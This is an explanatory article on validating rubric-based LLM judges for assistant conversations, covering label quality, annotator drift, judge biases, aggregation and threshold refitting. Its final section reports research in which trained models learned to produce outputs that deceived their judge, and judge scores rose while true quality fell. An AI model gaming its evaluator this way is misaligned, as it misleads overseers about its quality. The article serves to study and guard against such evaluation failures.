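Satisfaction can be the wrong label for quality. Users differ in what satisfies them, and a single rating can hide separate qualities such as relevance and task completion, as Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2023) point out in *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*. Users also often ask because they don't know the answer, so many cannot tell whether the one they get is correct.

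In this made-up example, the item is "the assistant presents its answer without reservations".

| User | Answer | Conversations | Item is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Correct | 50 | 30 |
| Satisfied | Wrong | 20 | 18 |
| Dissatisfied | Correct | 10 | 2 |
| Dissatisfied | Wrong | 20 | 8 |

The item is true of 69% of the satisfying conversations and 33% of the others, so a selection program would keep it as a SAT item. But it is also true of 65% of the wrong answers and 53% of the correct ones. A team that acted on this item would train its assistant to hide uncertainty. Held-out testing would miss the problem, because the item would separate satisfied users from dissatisfied ones just as well on new conversations.

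The remedy is to add a second label that does not depend on the user's opinion. For a sample of conversations, the team can run the code, check the booking or ask an expert to verify the answer. It can then calculate how well each rubric item separates the conversations under each label. An item that scores higher when users are satisfied, but also when answers are wrong, should not count towards quality, though it may still help to predict ratings.

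#### Rare failures

Abolghasemi and colleagues examined how a shortage of failures affects satisfaction estimates in MWOZ and SGD, where only about 6% of the ratings indicated dissatisfaction. To get more failures, they had GPT-4 rewrite the assistant's last reply so that a satisfying exchange became unsatisfying, or the reverse. Human annotators kept only the rewrites that changed the verdict, which were 64% of those for MWOZ and 80% of those for SGD.

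They then tested several models on the original and the rewritten MWOZ conversations. BERT, a small language model that they trained on the ratings, was 95.3% accurate on the originals and 3.5% accurate on the rewrites. These are exactly the shares of satisfying conversations in the two sets, so BERT had evidently labelled every conversation satisfying. Showing it the unsatisfying training examples 20 times as often raised its accuracy on the rewrites only to 12.3%.

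Zephyr, a language model with 7 billion parameters, saw a few examples in its prompt and did much better on the rewrites (89.0%). Its published scores imply that it recognised 465 of the 524 unsatisfying rewrites but only 15 of the 40 unsatisfying originals. Failures that GPT-4 wrote on purpose were apparently much easier to spot than natural ones. These models are all old, but the same could happen with newer ones, so a team should not use artificial failures to estimate how many real ones its rubric will catch.

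Rewritten conversations are better for testing individual items. The two versions differ only in the last reply, so an item that depends on the topic or on the user's earlier politeness will score about the same on both, while the score of an item that responds to the quality of the reply should change.

When poor conversations are rare, a rubric's warnings are also less reliable than in a balanced test. RUBICON's rubric flagged 14 of 25 poor conversations and one of 25 good ones, so 93% of its warnings were right. If only 5% of conversations were poor, the same rates would produce 28 correct warnings and 38 false alarms per 1,000 conversations, so only 42% of the warnings would be right. A developer can use equal groups to select rubric items, but should set the threshold and calculate precision using the proportions found in real traffic.

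#### Annotators who change their standards

People often work out what they want while they are grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this "criteria drift". They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, turns them into automatic checks, and selects the checks that best match the user's own grades. The practitioners were evaluating a model that picked out the names of well-known people and things from tweets.

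Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Some participants changed earlier grades. One instead marked outputs as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite no longer thinking they were bad. Such labels can look consistent without reflecting the annotator's opinion.

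The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes. Their criteria might have settled with more time, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria depended on which outputs people saw, and a new model or prompt produces new kinds of output. They suggest asking people to grade again when the outputs change.

A more recent paper by some of the same researchers, *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), supports the basic finding. Its 12 participants, who had experience with LLM judges, also discovered their criteria gradually as they read the model's output. The researchers then built Attune, a tool that saves users' own scores for selected examples and compares the judge's scores with them after every change to the criteria. This shows whether a change helped, but the saved scores may also need revising if the user's standards have changed.

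In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured how consistent people are over a longer period. They had 63 researchers rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers weren't told that one idea appeared in both rounds. The intraclass correlation between its two ratings was only 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings.

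Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted an LLM judge to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the rating of the repeated idea had risen by 0.44. After correcting for that rise, they found no improvement (−0.16, 95% interval −0.77 to 0.45). The rise was not statistically significant either, so the study is better evidence that individual ratings are unreliable than that standards moved in one direction. Research ideas may also be harder to rate than conversations. The study found no significant change in how much weight people gave to qualities such as clarity and originality, which is more encouraging for rubrics.

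If an annotator's standards change during labelling, the rubric can gain items that don't track quality. Suppose an annotator reads conversations in date order and becomes stricter halfway through. If the assistant started adding links to its replies at about that point in the sequence, links will be more common in the conversations labelled poor, and an item that penalises links may enter the rubric. Shuffling the conversations before labelling prevents this.

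Annotators should also read a few dozen varied conversations before they agree on written criteria, and review their early labels at the end. Repeating some conversations without telling the annotators shows how consistent they are. Practice alone may not make their labels accurate. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds but not necessarily more accurate. Some judged credibility by the number of sources, without checking whether the sources were real or relevant.

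### What a sound validation would report

A single accuracy figure cannot rule out all these problems. A team that publishes a rubric, or relies on one to decide what to release, should report:

- how it sampled the conversations, who labelled them and by what criteria, and how well annotators agreed with one another and with their own earlier labels;
- how many candidate items and finished rubrics it tried;
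- the separation on the selection data and on held-out conversations, with an interval for the latter, and the separation that selection achieves with shuffled labels;
- the number of good and poor conversations that the rubric classified correctly, and the precision expected in real traffic;
- the results without reaction items and with the user's final comments removed;
- how well the scores match a separate measure of success, such as whether the code runs;
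- the results of simple alternatives, including conversation length and a judge's overall score.

Agreement between several LLM judges cannot replace these checks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, warns that models which evaluate one another can become consistent while diverging from human judgment. For example, they may all prefer fluent answers to accurate ones. The survey recommends comparing the judges' ratings with human ratings or with task outcomes.

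Finding enough failures takes the most work. To estimate within about 10 percentage points what share of poor conversations a rubric catches, a team needs roughly 100 poor conversations. If 5% of traffic is poor, the team must label about 2,000 random conversations to find that many. It can reduce the work by labelling a larger share of low-scoring conversations than of the rest, then weighting the results to match real traffic. It must still label some high-scoring conversations, because the failures that the rubric misses will be among them.

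## When does the judge misapply a rubric?

A good rubric item helps only if the judge applies it correctly. Judges are usually more accurate on concrete questions, such as whether the assistant completed a booking, than on graded impressions, such as how natural it sounded. They also make systematic errors, such as overlooking faults in text they wrote themselves, and asking the same judge again rarely corrects these errors. Most measurements of these errors come from single responses, so their size in whole conversations is less certain.

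### How well do judges agree with people on conversations?

*ToolTurns* (2026) tests AI agents that use software tools during multi-turn dialogues. Its judge agreed fairly well with people on whether an agent had succeeded (kappa 0.68), and less well on five aspects of dialogue quality (0.53). In *NC-Bench* (2026), the judge only had to name what a reply did, such as repeating or paraphrasing an earlier message. On 60 replies, two judges reached kappas of 0.75 and 0.82 with a human annotator. A judge can also agree with people on graded scores. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), three people scored 100 multi-turn travel-planning sessions from 1 to 5, and the judge differed from them only about as much as they differed from one another.

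*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) compares yes/no and graded questions on the same conversations, with five human labels for each turn. All five people agreed in about a quarter of cases, and in those the judge's agreement with them was 0.93 on the yes/no question and 0.63 on the graded one. Part of this gap is unavoidable because a graded scale has more wrong answers. Asking the judge to explain its answer did not help.

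Kappa can be misleading when nearly all conversations are good. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of emotional-support dialogues, the judge agreed with human raters on 70% of one system's dialogues (kappa 0.57) and 87% of another's (kappa 0.19). The raters scored almost all of the second system's dialogues highly, so chance agreement was high and kappa was low. The sample had only 30 dialogues.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested the recent models GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judges. On FED-Dialogue, a set of whole dialogues, the judges chose the same level as the human label 47–57% of the time, compared with 65% for an individual human rater. On weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, the human raters did no better than the judges (0.29 for the raters, about 0.35 for the judges).

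Even accurate scores may not measure what a team cares about. In *ToolTurns*, the ranking of agents by rubric score correlated at only 0.23 with the ranking by completed dialogues.

### Missed dissatisfaction

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted SPUR's items to find individual messages in which users showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Their judge was GPT-4o, now an old model. To check it, four annotators labelled 50 multi-turn conversations, with at least two people on each, and settled disagreements by discussion.

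| | Precision | Recall | Kappa, judge and final labels | Kappa between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | about 73% | about 73% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Dissatisfaction | 83% | 48% | 0.50 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o was usually right when it flagged a message as dissatisfied, but it missed more than half of the dissatisfied messages. Its kappas are almost as high as the annotators', though the comparison slightly favors GPT-4o, because the annotators' kappas measure their agreement before discussion and GPT-4o's measure its agreement with the labels set afterward.

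The judge may have missed so many dissatisfied users because they seldom complain openly. Half of the reasons the annotators recorded for dissatisfaction were requests for a revision or repeated questions, and only about 10% were open expressions of frustration or anger. A request like "Make it shorter" could be a complaint or the next step in the work.

A team can correct the total for these errors if it has measured precision and recall on its own data:

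true number ≈ number the judge found × precision / recall

With GPT-4o's rates, 100 warnings would imply about 172 dissatisfied messages. The correction does not show which messages the judge missed, and it fails if a new version of the assistant changes how users complain. The *UXBench* results showed that newer judges are still too lenient.

### Preference for the judge's own outputs

Judges often favour text that they or related models wrote. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that yes/no items do not prevent this, even though the judge does not compare two responses or choose a number.

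They had 12 models answer the same prompts and judge one another's answers. For two of the benchmarks, a program could check every item. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems, for which the judge had to say whether the code would pass each test. The researchers looked only at items that a response had failed:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

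If a judge wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models', the ratio is 1.5. A judge that wrongly passes both at the same rate has a ratio of 1. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has more subjective items, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. The table shows the largest model or models from each family.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
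|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench, but it judged 97% of all the tests correctly. Its errors were rare, though much more likely when it had written the code.

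A strong model's mistakes may simply be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared answers that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, so difficulty does not explain all of the bias. A judge's ability to recognize its own answers may also contribute. Among the nine open-weight judges, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for answers that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not.

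The bias also extends to other models in the judge's family, for which GPT-5's ratio was 11.9 on LiveCodeBench. On HealthBench, relative to how they scored the other models, GPT-5 raised its own score by almost 5 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 11. Differences this large could easily change a ranking. Self-preference was stronger on items that describe a fault, as DSAT items do, and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals.

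A majority vote of five judges from different model families cut GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench from 20.2 to 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the changes were too small to be sure of. The judges' accuracy mattered more than the variety of families. Dropping items on which the judges often disagreed also helped, but more reasoning did not.

All of these judges evaluated only the last reply, so the size of the bias in whole conversations is unknown. The bias matters most when a team compares assistants built on different models, but it could also weaken the selection of rubric items. If the judge and the assistant are the same model, the judge will pass some of the assistant's failures. This will raise the scores of poor conversations more than those of good ones, because poor conversations contain more failures. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from another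 model family.

### Scores that crowd together

Judges can give most responses the same middling score, such as 3 out of 5, as Rao and Callison-Burch note in the *Autorubric* paper. On the 100 synthetic chatbot conversations mentioned earlier, a test set called CHARM-100, Gemini 3 Flash's scores crowded at the top instead:

| Item | Errors |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The judge passed 11 of 28 inaccurate replies and failed 2 of 72 accurate ones |
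| Satisfaction | It chose "very satisfied" 61 times; the reference labels have 19 |
| Helpfulness | It chose "very helpful" 64 times; the reference labels have 20 |
| Naturalness | It chose "very natural" 62 times; the reference labels have 36 |
| Specificity | It rated all 21 "moderately specific" replies "very specific" |
| Response length | It found 14 of 20 replies that were too brief, but only 2 of 14 that were too long |

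The judge gave a rating of "very satisfied" to 27 of the 28 replies whose reference rating was "somewhat satisfied". It could still distinguish good replies from poor ones, and its total scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference. But it could hardly distinguish decent replies from excellent ones, which is a problem for a team whose assistant is already decent.

The conversations are single-turn, and a language model also wrote the reference labels. A second round of annotation on 50 conversations matched the labels reasonably well (average kappa 0.69) but less well on length (0.51), so some of the judge's errors are debatable.

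Judges can also be too strict. In Rao and Callison-Burch's later comparison, all three LLM judges gave lower average ratings than people on six of seven sets with graded items. A developer therefore can't correct a judge's scores by subtracting a standard amount, and has to compare them with human scores on the product's own conversations.

Another remedy is to train a judge that treats the levels as ordered. Ordinary training treats them as unrelated categories, so mistaking a 4 for a 5 costs as much as mistaking it for a 1. Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, added a penalty that grows with the distance:

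penalty = sum over k from 1 to K − 1 of (P(level ≤ k) − [1 if the true level ≤ k, otherwise 0])² / (K − 1)

K is the number of levels, and P is the judge's predicted probability. If the true level is 4 out of 5, the penalty is 0.25 for a confident 5 and 0.75 for a confident 1. On rubrics held out of its training data, RubriX chose the exact level 75% of the time and came within one level 98% of the time, compared with 50% and 88% for Qwen3-8B, the model it builds on. However, these rubrics came from the same sources as the training data. Jev, a competing judge, was more accurate than RubriX on most of eight sets of human labels.

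### Order, batching and length

#### The order of the options

A judge that picks a level from a list, as in a multiple-choice question, may favour certain positions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open-weight judges the same five levels in ten different orders, so that each level appeared twice in each position. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first (28%), and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

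For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine, so having only two options does not solve the problem. On 15–41% of prompts, the order of the options also changed which response scored highest.

The remedy is to average the scores over several random orders. For GPT-OSS-20B, this raised the correlation with human ratings by about 0.08, compared with asking the judge the same number of times in one fixed order. Judges with little bias gained little or nothing. Three orders gave about two-thirds of the benefit of ten.

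Xu and colleagues also found that the order of the items matters when one prompt contains several, though they tested this only on stories and news summaries. Keeping the order fixed at least exposes every conversation to the same bias, but a team that rearranges the prompt should refit its threshold.

#### Several items in one call

A judge that scores many items at once (batching) can let one answer influence another, and it may also pay too little attention to some items. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, answer yes more often, especially to items in the first part and middle of the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), batching had small and mixed effects on the scoring of deep-research tasks.

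Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three judges with one rubric item per call and with items batched together, on material that included whole dialogues, and reached the same main conclusions. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference with one item per call. Batching therefore seems acceptable with a strong judge, and a developer can check this by scoring a few dozen conversations both ways.

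#### Length

Besides favoring longer answers, judges may fail to detect padding, as Gemini 3 Flash did on CHARM-100. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference grew with response length on LiveCodeBench and HealthBench, perhaps because long answers are harder to check.

No one seems to have directly measured how a judge's accuracy changes with the length of a conversation. A judge can more easily overlook the one message that matters in a long transcript. An item such as "the assistant repeats itself" is also more likely to be true of a long conversation, so scores may change with length even if the judge makes no mistakes. A team can compare the judge's accuracy on the short and long conversations it has labelled.

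### Adding up the answers

A rubric can go wrong even after the judge has answered every item sensibly. RUBICON's five-point scale assumes equal steps, so moving from "disagree" to "neutral" counts as much as moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". The following made-up example compares RUBICON's conversion with another that keeps the phrases in the same order:

| Conversation | "The assistant finds the cause" | "The assistant supplies a fix" | Points 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | Points 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 |
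|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | strongly agree | disagree | 12.5 | 11 |
| Y | agree | agree | 15 | 10 |

Y wins with equal steps and X with unequal ones. The judge's answers alone cannot show which conversion is right.

Adding the points also gives every item equal weight, because one step up on any item cancels one step down on any other. A developer with enough labelled conversations can learn how much each answer should count, as Hashemi and colleagues did with a neural network. When there are few labels, it is easier to try several reasonable ways of converting answers to points and check whether the verdicts change.

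#### Items that do not apply

RUBICON counts an item that doesn't apply as neutral. If the user never supplied a file, answering "neutral" to the DSAT item "the assistant cannot open the user's file" subtracts 5 points, while "strongly disagree" subtracts none. The judge could reasonably choose either answer, so the same conversation's total may vary by 5 points. The conversation may also score lower than one in which the assistant opened a file successfully.

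Neutral answers cancel out only if equal numbers of SAT and DSAT items do not apply. If six SAT items and two DSAT items do not apply, the neutral answers add 30 points and subtract 10, so the conversation gains 20 points from irrelevant items.

*Autorubric* lets the judge answer "cannot assess". The developer then chooses whether to skip the item, give it zero or partial credit, or count it as a failure. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted yes/no items, of which six apply and the assistant satisfies five. If the judge answers "cannot assess" for the other four, skipping them gives a score of 5/6, or 83%, while giving them zero credit gives 50%.

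Skipping items that don't apply is usually fairer, but it relies on the judge to recognise which ones do. On CHARM-100's specificity item, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash answered "not applicable" 16 times and was right only six times. It also missed three of the nine replies where the item did not apply. It may be safer to ask the judge a simpler question first, such as whether the user supplied a file.

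### Consistent but wrong

Developers often test a judge by running it twice, which can reveal little, as Tiwari (2026) showed in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. Two small judges run on a local computer scored each of 300 short responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same responses.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average difference from people |
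|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | +23 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | +10 points |

The more consistent judge was less accurate. Disagreement among the human raters cannot explain the low correlations, since their ratings had an average correlation of 0.97. Response length explained little of the problem either, though half of the responses had no more than 77 characters. Both judges are old, and the responses were single replies from GPT-2, a very weak model, so current judges should do better. But repeating the judgments only averages out random errors, so it won't correct a judge that consistently misreads an item.

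Rao and Callison-Burch reached a similar result with stronger judges when they tested *Autorubric*'s safeguards on 80 of the CHARM-100 conversations. The standard setup shuffles the options, shows the judge three scored examples, and skips items that don't apply. The table shows how often the judge's answer exactly matched the reference, and by how many percentage points this changed with other setups.

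| Setup | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| Without shuffling | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| Without examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Without any safeguards | −3.1 | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Same judge asked three or five times | about +1 | −2.0 to −4.1 | +2.1 to +5.4 |

The choice of model mattered far more than any safeguard, and no safeguard helped all three models. The researchers ran each setup only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In a separate test on chemistry answers, adding five scored examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, improving 54 verdicts but worsening 32.

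A panel of different models should help if the models make different mistakes. On CHARM-100, a majority vote of the three judges was right 57.1% of the time, less often than Gemini alone. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of newer judges, the LLM judges shared errors with Jev, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to an LLM judge cut costs but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with ideal cut-offs.

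Panels are thus better at reducing a bias that belongs to one model, such as self-preference, than errors that most models share.

### Replacing the judge

A threshold fitted with one judge may be wrong for another, even if both rank conversations the same way. Suppose good conversations average 20 points and poor ones 0, so the threshold is 10. A more generous judge gives them averages of 32 and 12. The gap is still 20, but the average poor conversation now passes.

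Judges often rank systems in the same order but give them different scores. In the *Autorubric* paper, Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash score reports from three research systems on the same 931 yes/no items. Both ranked the systems in the same order, but Gemini's scores were higher by 15, 12 and 4 points out of 100. Subtracting a constant would not have corrected the difference because it varied so much between systems. The gap between the top two systems was statistically significant with Claude as the judge but not with Gemini. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) also reports stable rankings but different absolute scores, in conversations on emotionally and ethically sensitive subjects.

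After rescoring its labelled conversations with the new judge, a team should fit a new threshold and check each item's separation. The old judge's answers determined which items entered the rubric, and the new judge may apply some of them differently. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it is worth rescoring a small fixed set of conversations regularly.

### Training against the judge

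Some teams also use rubric scores to train the assistant. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour that exploits the judge's errors, so scores can rise faster than quality.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used scores from a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate those scores, then used the judges to train other models. With judges that scored responses directly, the judges' scores kept rising during training while the scores from GPT-OSS-120B began to fall. Giving these judges rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B did not prevent this divergence.

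Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to produce outputs that deceived the judges, as the researchers found when they read the outputs. A second judge can miss this problem too. GPT-OSS-120B also scored the models highly, which made the reasoning judges seem to work, and GPT-4.1 gave the same outputs high scores on a public benchmark.

Smaller-scale optimisation carries a similar risk. Rao and Callison-Burch used rubric feedback to rewrite the instructions for a model that reviews scientific papers. Its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, but 40–60% of the reviews still contained invented details, even though the rubric penalised these. They also trained a small model on rubric scores. Its score on validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, then fell to 0.629 as training continued. When a different judge scored new responses from the best version, the improvement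 was only 0.023, which could be chance.

A team that trains on a rubric should keep some human-labelled conversations and outcome checks out of training. If the rubric score rises but results on these do not, the team should stop and read the highest-scoring conversations, where the model is most likely to have exploited the judge.
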